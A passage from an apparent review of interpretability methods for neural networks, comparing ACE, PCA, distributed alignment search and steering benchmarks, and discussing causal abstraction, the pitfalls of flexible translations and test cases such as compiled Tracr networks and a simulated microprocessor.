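The eigenvalues of $A$ have the same meaning as in a recurrent network, so a complex pair of magnitude 1, for example, means a rotation. They don't depend on the choice of axes, so we can use them to compare networks whose cores point in different directions.

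### The small circle comes first

In the two-circle network, the Jacobian is the same for every input because the scores are linear. Its columns for units 1 and 2 are zero because the output depends only on the small circle. Both $H_c^\top H_c$ and $J^\top J$ are diagonal, so each squared singular value is the product of the matching diagonal entries. The table lists these numbers for each unit, both for the original output and for the version that adds scores from both circles.

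| Plane | Activity | Sensitivity, original output | Product | Sensitivity, output using both | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCs 1 and 2 (large circle) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 125 |
| PCs 3 and 4 (small circle) | 2.5 | 12.5 | 31.25 | 12.5 | 31.25 |

With the original output, ACE selects the small circle, which PCA ranks last, and gives the large circle a value of exactly zero. With the output that uses both circles, the sensitivity is the same in every direction, so ACE ranks directions as PCA does, as Schiffman proves for the general case. The first two directions span the large circle, which is sufficient but not necessary, because the small circle can replace it.

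A core can also include directions that don't affect the output. In Makelov and colleagues' copying network, the hidden layer is $(x,0,x)$ and the output is $2h_2+h_3$. ACE gives the direction $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$, which includes the disconnected unit 1 because it varies together with unit 3. The dormant unit 2 is left out, despite its large weight, because it never varies.

### A Markov chain with four states

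Schiffman first applied ACE to three one-layer transformers trained on sequences from a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. The chain has four states. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.75 and otherwise moves to the next, returning to the first after the fourth. The best possible predictor is right 75% of the time, and random guessing is right 25% of the time.

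In each network, ACE reduced the 64-dimensional activations to a core of three dimensions. Keeping only the core left accuracy at 74.8%, and removing it lowered accuracy to 24–26%. The cores of different networks were nearly perpendicular, at angles of 76 to 89 degrees, but they held almost the same information. After the best linear matching of their coordinates, the correlations between two cores ranged from 0.93 to 0.999. The weakest of the three correlations best distinguishes the cores from random subspaces. In a repetition with twelve networks, it averaged 0.95 for the cores and 0.16 for random subspaces, whereas the strongest was 0.89 even for random subspaces.

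The chain's transition matrix has eigenvalues 1, $0.75 \pm 0.25i$ and 0.5. The eigenvalue 1 corresponds to the long-run average, which centring removes. The operators fitted in the three cores had the pair $0.75 \pm 0.25i$ and a third eigenvalue between 0.48 and 0.51.

The inputs alone can produce this match, so it is not strong evidence about the networks' algorithm. Suppose we assign each of the four tokens an arbitrary point in three dimensions, with the points not all in one plane, and fit $A$ to the points for a long sequence from the chain. The best prediction of the next point depends only on the transition probabilities, so $A$ has the same three eigenvalues even though no network is involved. The keep and remove tests are therefore better evidence here than the eigenvalues.

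PCA did equally well on this task. Its first three components spanned almost the same subspace as the core and passed both tests. ACE was better at showing how many directions to keep. Three or four ACE directions accounted for 99.9% of the sum of the squared singular values, while 43 to 46 principal components were needed to account for 99.9% of the variance.

### Cores that grow after grokking

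For modular addition, Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers with $p=53$. They grokked at about epoch 800, and cores that passed both tests appeared at the same time. To fit an operator, Schiffman averaged the core's coordinates over all inputs with the same answer $c$ and looked for a matrix that takes each average to the next:

$$\bar z_{c+1} \approx A\bar z_c$$

Before grokking, the eigenvalues were scattered inside the unit circle. At grokking they moved onto it, so raising the answer by one rotates the average. Unlike fitting waves, this method doesn't require us to specify a circle or a frequency beforehand, which is an advantage. However, the operator describes only how the answers are arranged. Clock and Pizza can both produce this arrangement, so we can't tell from the eigenvalues which of them a network uses.

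When training continued to epoch 20,000 with weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed, but the number that had to be removed to reduce accuracy to chance rose sharply. The networks had evidently spread the same computation over more and more circles. The cores stayed compact if Schiffman switched weight decay off shortly after grokking.

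Weight decay can make a solution more elaborate because it penalises the squares of the weights. Suppose the right answer needs a total lead of 1 and each circle contributes its amplitude. One circle then needs an amplitude of 1. Ten circles need only 0.1 each, and their squared amplitudes add up to 0.1 instead of 1, so weight decay favours using ten.

Schiffman also reports that the number of frequencies in the late operators approached 26, the maximum for $p=53$. That count is weaker evidence when the core is so large, because even random averages can produce all 26 frequencies. The 53 centred averages can span at most 52 dimensions. If they span all 52, there is always a matrix that takes each average exactly to the next. Applying it 53 times returns every average to its start, so its eigenvalues lie on the unit circle at all 26 frequencies. Schiffman checked some fits on held-out steps,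 but counted frequencies from fits to all the steps. The removal tests do not have this problem.

The same reasoning about redundancy led to a prediction for the delay between memorising the training pairs and generalising:

$$\tau = -\Omega\,\ln\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{crit}}}{p}\right)$$

With the fitted values $\Omega \approx 3{,}800$ steps and $p_{\text{crit}} \approx 21$, the formula gives a delay of about 4,300 steps for $p=31$ and 890 for $p=101$. Networks with $p \le 17$ did not grok within 50,000 steps. A larger $p$ also means more training pairs, so Schiffman tested the effect of extra data by training other networks on several separate copies of the $p=31$ task. These networks were 18% to 34% slower than the formula predicts for $p=31$, which suggests that the extra data did not cause the speed-up.

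### One axis for subject–verb agreement

Schiffman then applied ACE to six language models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. After a phrase such as "The key to the cabinets", the model should score singular verbs higher than plural ones. The function $f$ was the combined score of "are" and "were" minus that of "is" and "was". In every model, ACE found a single dominant axis in the last few layers.

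The table shows how often a randomly chosen plural prompt got a higher value of $f$ than a randomly chosen singular one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the preference is reversed.

| Activation | Range over the six models |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.81–0.93 |
| Only the axis kept | 0.92–1.00 |
| Axis removed | 0.10–0.24 |
| Position on the axis reversed | 0.02–0.09 |

Reversing the axis also affected free text. When Schiffman reversed it while GPT-2 Medium continued the opening of the American Declaration of Independence, the model wrote that "all men is created equal". It also made errors with verbs that $f$ did not include, such as "has" and "have".

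Keeping only the axis improved agreement in every model. This improvement is still a departure from the original behaviour, as it was for the bracket network that did better with simplified attention. Removing the axis lowered the score to well below chance. The second noun in these prompts always differs in number from the subject, so the models may have started making the verb agree with the nearer noun. If so, other directions still carry information about number.

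The analysis also finds a single dimension partly because it uses the gradient of one output number with few layers remaining. That gradient hardly changes from prompt to prompt, so a second direction has little chance to appear.

Schiffman compared the ACE axis with PC1 and with the direction that the output weights assign to the verbs, and neither passed both tests. This comparison does not show whether a later principal component would have done better. The difference between the average activations for singular and plural prompts was close to the ACE axis (cosine 0.92). Schiffman proves that the first ACE direction is exactly this difference when there are two classes and a linear output fitted by least squares.

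### Two sites for indirect objects

In the last task, the one with Mary and John, the model has to name the person who receives something. At the final token, ACE found cores of 7 to 21 dimensions in the six models. Keeping only the core preserved the right answer, with a score of 1.00 on the same scale, and reversing it produced the wrong name almost every time. But removing the core still left scores of 0.80 to 1.00, so it was sufficient but not necessary, like the large circle when the output uses both circles.

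Schiffman therefore extracted cores at two positions, the repeated name and the final token. Together they had between 16 and 143 dimensions. On sentences with new wording and new names, removing both cores lowered the scores to between 0.53 and 0.69. The next table compares these cores with the same numbers of principal components, on the sentences Schiffman used for extraction.

| Model | Kept, ACE | Kept, PCA | Removed, ACE | Removed, PCA |
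|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

Truncating the activations alone gives no reason to prefer ACE. The removal test clearly distinguishes the methods, most of all in Llama-3.1, where removing 67 principal components made no difference.

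The comparison is biased towards ACE because Schiffman chose the number of dimensions so that removing the ACE cores would lower these scores to 0.55. On a separate set of prompts, however, the three GPT-2 models scored 0.52 to 0.55 without the ACE cores and 0.70 to 0.92 without the principal components. A more serious problem is that ACE used the differences in activations between paired sentences in which only the repeated name changes, while PCA used ordinary activations. Running PCA on the same differences would show how much of the improvement comes from the gradients.

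Schiffman also fitted a linear operator from the core at the repeated name to the core at the final token, using undisturbed activations. When Schiffman replaced the first core's coordinates with those from the paired sentence, the operator predicted 61% to 87% of the resulting change in the second core. An operator fitted to shuffled pairs predicted almost none of it. Operators from other models still explained 60% on average after a linear matching of the cores. This is the paper's best evidence for a step of an algorithm, because the operator predicts the effect of an intervention that was not used to fit it. However, the operator covers only the transfer between the two positions, not how the model detects that a name has been repeated.

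### What ACE needs in advance

A researcher can make a PCA plot without first deciding which computation to look for, but ACE requires a function $f$ and suitable inputs, so it can't reveal a computation that nobody has thought to look for. In the network with an easy and a hard feature, someone who defined $f$ as the easy answer alone would miss the parity feature, as would someone who looked at a plot of two components.

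The operator is also linear, so it can represent a rotation by a fixed angle but not the doubling of an angle in the Pizza algorithm. Schiffman suggests nonlinear versions for such cases. The Jacobians measure the effect of very small changes, and language models often respond little to these even along directions where a large change matters. Schiffman cautions that passing both tests doesn't guarantee that every dimension of a core is necessary or that the altered activations resemble natural ones.

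### Searching for a variable of a known algorithm

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which trained the directions in the GPT-2 and calendar experiments, requires researchers to specify even more in advance. They must state a candidate algorithm before searching the activations for its variables, so *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes DAS as a "what-then-where" method.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrates the procedure with column addition. For 17 + 25 the carry is 1. If we replace it with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, the algorithm gives 32 instead of 42. DAS makes the same change in the network by patching a subspace from the 30 + 47 run into the 17 + 25 run. It adjusts the subspace by gradient descent so that the network's answers match the altered algorithm's as often as possible. The share of answers that match is called the interchange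 intervention accuracy. Grant and colleagues explain that, to handle several variables, DAS learns a transformation that gives each variable its own perpendicular subspace and leaves one more for irrelevant activity. The original method needed a manual search for the size of each subspace, but a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the sizes too.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, reports perfect matches in two experiments, one on whether two things are equal and one on whether one word implies another. In the second experiment, however, the subspace consisted of smaller parts that encoded the identity of the words. A network can therefore match the candidate algorithm perfectly on this test and still compute its answer differently.

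### Principal components in the benchmarks

*MIB* compares DAS with methods that don't use the candidate algorithm to construct their directions. Their directions are single coordinates, principal components or sparse autoencoder features, and a trained mask then selects the ones whose swaps best match the algorithm. The table gives the percentage accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers.

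| Directions | Continent of a city | Position of answer, simple questions | Position of answer, science questions | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 | 77 | 74 | 54 |
| Single coordinates | 68 | 66 | 69 | 47 |
| Principal components | 62 | 53 | 72 | 37 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 64 | 58 | 55 | 38 |
| Whole activation | 53 | 46 | 47 | 35 |

Principal components usually did worse than the network's own coordinates, although they came close to DAS on the science questions. *MIB* suggests that the weak result on the simple questions may be due to computing the components from only about 100 examples. The mask could choose any component, including those with little variance, so the scores show how well a variable lines up with individual components, but not whether the leading ones matter.

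All the methods did poorly on the carry, and *MIB* suggests that the models may not have a carry variable. That would fit the evidence that Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers using circles with several different periods. A low score can therefore be evidence against the candidate algorithm as well as against the method.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that nonlinear extensions of DAS raised the score for continents from 75% to as much as 84%, but warn that such flexible methods may find variables that the model doesn't contain. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a method that uses local regions of activation space and finds its components without labels. It consistently beat PCA and the other unsupervised methods on *MIB* tasks and often rivalled supervised ones.

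PCA did worse on *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering, which means changing a model's text by altering its activations. *AxBench* tested 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models. For detection, each method had to recognise passages that contain a concept, and was scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For steering, another language model rated the altered text from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent.

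| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PC1 | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear classifier recognised concepts almost as well as any method but steered slightly worse than PC1, so a steering score is a poor measure of what a direction represents. The score also depends on how researchers choose the directions. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled sparse autoencoder features using tagged posts from online forums. These features steered almost as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that had steered far better than sparse autoencoder features in *AxBench*.

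### Why steering is a poor test of a shape

In *AxBench*, "PCA" means PC1 of the activations from texts that contain the concept. Centring removes what these texts have in common, including much of the concept, so PC1 describes how they differ. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference when they included texts without the concept, but even then the concept is only one of many things that vary between texts. These results are a good reason not to use PC1 as the direction of a concept.

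A circle, however, needs two components, and we use it by rotating it. Steering instead adds the same vector to every activation. In the small circle of the two-circle network, adding $(3,0)$ pushes all five points into the same wedge of the map, so the network outputs 1 for every input. Rotating the circle by 144 degrees moves each point in a different direction and raises every output by one. These five moves sum to zero, so adding a single vector to every point cannot reproduce them.

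## What would show that a known algorithm has been recovered

A claim that a network uses a particular algorithm can have four degrees of support, each harder to reach than the one before:

1. The network gives the algorithm's outputs.
2. We can read the algorithm's intermediate quantities from the activations.
3. Changing those quantities in the activations changes the output as the algorithm predicts.
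4. No rival algorithm passes the same tests equally well.

A PCA plot alone lets us, at most, read quantities from the activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, grade evidence similarly, using Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. They place PCA on the bottom rung with other observations, patching and ablation on the middle rung, and tests of necessity or uniqueness at the top. They compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of them, the wording could suggest more than the method supports, and in 12.4% the gap was two rungs.

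These figures depend on how we read a few common verbs. The scheme puts "encodes" and "represents" on the top rung, but many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that they can read a quantity from the activations. Recoding the most conventional phrases lowers the share to 47%. Language models also did most of the annotation, and seven of them agreed only moderately on how strong each claim was. As Joshi and colleagues stress, the study is better evidence that researchers use these words loosely than that their findings are wrong.

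### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a precise way of saying that changes to a network have the effects an algorithm predicts. We need a translation $\tau$ from the network's state to the algorithm's variables. We can then change the network, run it and translate the result, or make the matching change in the algorithm and run that. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if both routes always give the same result:

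$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $L$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm, $i$ is a change to the network and $\omega(i)$ is the matching change to the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that this is what it means for a system to implement an algorithm, provided we allow only suitable translations.

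One algorithm for adding three numbers first computes $a+b$ and then adds $c$. For the input (1, 2, 3), the partial sum is 3 and the result is 6. If we replace the partial sum with the one from (4, 5, 7), which is 9, the algorithm returns $9+3=12$. Another algorithm computes $b+c$ first and then adds $a$. If we replace its partial sum with the one from (4, 5, 7), which is 12, it returns $1+12=13$.

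The three networks below always add correctly:

| Network | Hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | $(a+b,\ c)$ | $h_1+h_2$ |
| B | $(a,\ b,\ c)$ | $h_1+h_2+h_3$ |
| C | $(a,\ b+c,\ a+b)$ | $h_1+h_2$ |

In network A, swapping unit 1 gives 12, as the first algorithm predicts. The rival algorithm can't match this layer under any translation, because the second inputs (4, 5, 7) and (5, 4, 7) produce the same activations, but the rival predicts 13 for one and 12 for the other.

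In network B, swapping units 1 and 2 gives 12, and swapping units 2 and 3 gives 13. Both algorithms pass every test of this kind, although the network adds all three numbers at once.

In network C, unit 3 holds $a+b$ but has no connection to the output. We can read this partial sum perfectly, but swapping unit 3 leaves the answer at 6. Swapping unit 2 changes it to 13, so this network adds $b$ and $c$ first.

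Trained networks rarely give each variable its own units. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, such as both pairs matching. Researchers found no group of units corresponding to "the first pair matches", but they found the variable after rotating the hidden layer's axes. Changing to principal components is also a rotation. More flexible transformations of the activations can find more variables, but they may find some that the network doesn't use.

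### When the translation does the computing

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the translation, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, at least for changes that come from swapping in values from other inputs. The proof has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
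- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Since every input has its own activation, a sufficiently flexible translation can work like a lookup table. It can, in effect, look up the two inputs involved in a swap and return an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm would give.

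Their experiments show that such translations can also be learned. In a three-layer network that compares two pairs of objects, linear translations worked much worse at the third layer than at the earlier ones. Nonlinear translations worked almost perfectly at every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on which kind of translation was used. Even in an untrained network, nonlinear translations reached over 80% accuracy.

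They then tested Pythia language models on the task with Mary and John, using an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the order of the names. The two smallest models never learned the task. Yet before any training, nonlinear translations matched the algorithm almost perfectly in models of every size. An untrained model can't name the right person, so the translation must be supplying the missing computation. Running the same search on an untrained copy is therefore an essential control.

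Sutter and colleagues describe their theorem as a form of extreme overfitting. One experiment supports that description, because the learned translation failed on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training. Linear translations also tracked the largest model's own accuracy much more closely during training. The researchers see this as an intuitive reason to prefer linear translations, but say they can't justify it formally.

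The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem for loose definitions of when a physical system carries out a computation. Geiger and colleagues suggest choosing the permitted translations according to what we want an explanation to do, particularly to generalise and predict. A translation that fails on new names doesn't meet that standard.

### Linear translations can mislead too

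Network C shows that even a linear translation can supply a missing connection. We can describe its hidden layer by the three quantities $a+b$, $c$ and $a$, which are $h_3$, $h_1+h_2-h_3$ and $h_1$. For the input (1, 2, 3), the activation is (1, 5, 3). If we raise $a+b$ from 3 to 9, hold the other two quantities fixed and convert back, we get (1, 11, 9). The network then outputs 12, as though it used $a+b$, because the translation adds the change in the disconnected unit to unit 2. Swapping along perpendicular directions, as we do with principal components, can't produce this result in network C.

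In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) call such a combination a parasite feature. They prove that a linear translation can create one whenever one direction cleanly separates two sufficiently compact groups of inputs and another direction steers the output. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. The steering direction doesn't have to be dormant, so Makelov and colleagues' illusions are a special case.

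In a deliberately absurd example built in Pythia-1B, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to determine whether the verb was singular or plural. A more important example was the carry in two-digit addition. *MIB* had failed to locate it in Llama-3.1-8B using rotations, but allowing one extra linear step in two dimensions was enough to make the swaps work.

To check this apparent carry, the researchers mapped the model's answers across those two dimensions, much as in latent space topography. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but all lay in the region where the answer stayed the same. Moving along the other diagonal changed the answer by ten. By contrast, in a map for subject–verb agreement, singular and plural prompts lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs. The researchers could also link the carry direction to changes other than ten, which is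 inconsistent with a real carry.

Removing the two dimensions reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is weaker evidence than the map, because removing random planes also had almost no effect and other parts of the model may compensate. Together, the results support *MIB*'s suggestion that the model may have no carry variable.

### More than one explanation

Network B matched two algorithms, but trained networks can match far more than two. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, examines networks small enough to search exhaustively. One has two hidden layers of three units each and computes exclusive or (XOR), the parity of two inputs.

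They first chose two of the many formulas for XOR and looked for units that could stand for each formula's intermediate steps. They found 159 assignments that correctly predicted the result of every swap, with at least one for each formula. They also worked in the other direction and found 85 parts of the network that computed XOR on their own. As series of logic gates, they averaged 536 consistent interpretations each.

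These totals overstate the disagreement about the algorithm because they count the same formula in a different set of units as a separate explanation. The 159 assignments involve only two formulas. XOR also has just four input pairs, apart from added noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. When the researchers trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to about four.

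The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that each performed this task.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not establish where a network represents each variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there can be several valid translations between a network and an algorithm.

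One reply is that explanations need not be unique if they let us predict and control the network. This is reasonable for engineering, but anyone who accepts it can no longer claim to have found *the* algorithm. Preferring the simplest explanation helps only partly. Several explanations may be equally simple, and one extra unit is a weak reason to reject an otherwise good one. Méloux and colleagues also suggest that an explanation should have to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

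An algorithm that matches a network imperfectly can be a better explanation than one that matches it perfectly. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that follows a simple algorithm except for one mistake. A second algorithm with that mistake built in matches the network better, but the simple one may be more useful because it lets us describe the exception as an error.

Rival algorithms are easiest to tell apart when they would fail in different ways, as Clock and Pizza would after truncation. It also helps to state the prediction before examining the activations, as Shai and colleagues did for belief states.

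### Quantities the network represents but does not pass on

In network C, we could read $a+b$ from a unit that had no effect. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a similar mismatch in trained transformers. The transformers received a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and had to give the digit in that position when $N$ is written in base $B$. The formula is

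$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

where $\lfloor\ \rfloor$ means rounding down. For $N=255$, $B=16$ and $D=1$, the quotient is 15.94, which rounds down to 15. The remainder after dividing by 16 is also 15, so the digit is 15.

The formula gives a candidate algorithm: compute $B^D$, divide, round down and take the remainder. Three 10-layer transformers gave the right digit for 99.83% of new combinations of numbers and bases. Linear regression on the activations at the token for $D$ also predicted the results of the first steps, with an $R^2$ of 1.00 for $B^D$ and 0.96 for the quotient, compared with 0.25 and 0.50 for regression on the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$. From these results alone, it would be reasonable to believe that the transformers followed the formula step by step.

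Darade and Thorat then changed what the answer positions received from that token. They kept the original prompt but replaced the token's attention keys and values with those from a second prompt that differed in only one of the three inputs. If the token passes on the quotient, changing any of the three should affect the answer.

| What differed in the second prompt | Original answer | Second prompt's answer |
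|---|---|---|
| $N$ only | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ only | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ only | 0% | 99.84% |

The answer positions therefore use this token only to determine which digit to output. A search for the most important attention connections supported this account. Keeping about 20% of them preserved 93.4% accuracy, and information about the three inputs stayed mostly separate until it reached the answer positions.

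The quotient was also fairly easy to read from untrained copies of the transformers. Random weights can mix the inputs in ways that make many functions of them readable, so a good reading need not reflect anything the network learned. Similarly, a smooth gradient in a PCA plot coloured by an intermediate quantity may not reflect anything learned.

The experiment rules out one route by which the intermediate results could have reached the answer, but it does not rule out the formula. Darade and Thorat did not work out what happens at the answer positions, where the transformers might still divide and take a remainder.

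### A microprocessor as a test case

We can also test a method on a machine whose workings we already know. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. They could record all 3,510 transistors while the chip started three video games, and could disable any transistor.

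Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest affected only one game, but they belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, so it would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Ablation correctly identified which transistors each game needed, but it didn't show what they did.

The researchers also reduced the activity to six dimensions using non-negative matrix factorisation, a relative of PCA that represents the data as sums of patterns without negative values. They compared the dimensions with 25 known signals on the chip. Two dimensions followed the two phases of the clock, which keeps the chip's operations in step, and another followed the signal for switching between reading from memory and writing to it.

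These signals are real and important, but they don't explain how the chip runs a program. The analysis didn't reveal the organisation engineers would describe, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers from its registers to an arithmetic unit. PCA would probably also have picked out the clock, since the clock makes many transistors switch together.

Jonas and Kording attribute the failure partly to the narrow range of activity, because the chip was only starting the games. They also note that the method is linear and cannot represent a hierarchy of parts. They add that someone with the right hypothesis about the chip's structure could test it fairly easily, but the analyses they tried produced few such hypotheses.

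### Networks compiled from programs

Compiled networks are a closer comparison for trained transformers. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a program into transformer weights. It converts operations on single tokens into MLP layers and operations that move information between tokens into attention layers. Each variable gets its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, so the researchers know what every direction means.

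One of their programs calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the text "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network's activations have 14 dimensions, two of which hold the program's main variables: whether the current letter is "x", and the fraction.

Two methods were used to compress the activations to eight dimensions. A projection trained to preserve the network's outputs and layer activations kept both main variables and discarded the separate indicators for "a", "b" and "c", which the program doesn't need. PCA did not make this selection, and the variances suggest why. If four letters are equally common and independent, the indicator for "a" has a variance of about 0.19, while the fraction of "x" after four letters, which is the program's output, has a variance of only about 0.05. PCA favors directions with high variance, so it may keep the indicator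 for an irrelevant letter before it keeps the output.

Compiled networks are an easy test in some respects. They keep their variables in separate, labelled subspaces, which trained networks don't usually do, and the compiler, Tracr, leaves out the normalisation steps that standard transformers use. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement. Other researchers have since used Tracr to evaluate an automatic method for finding circuits.

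Even a little training can change a compiled network enough that its source code no longer describes it exactly, even if its answers hardly change. Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled network that sorts numbers by freezing its original weights and training only the projection, with a penalty for differences from the original activations. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8. The program gives each possible target position its own dimension, whereas the compressed network seems to store the position as a single number.
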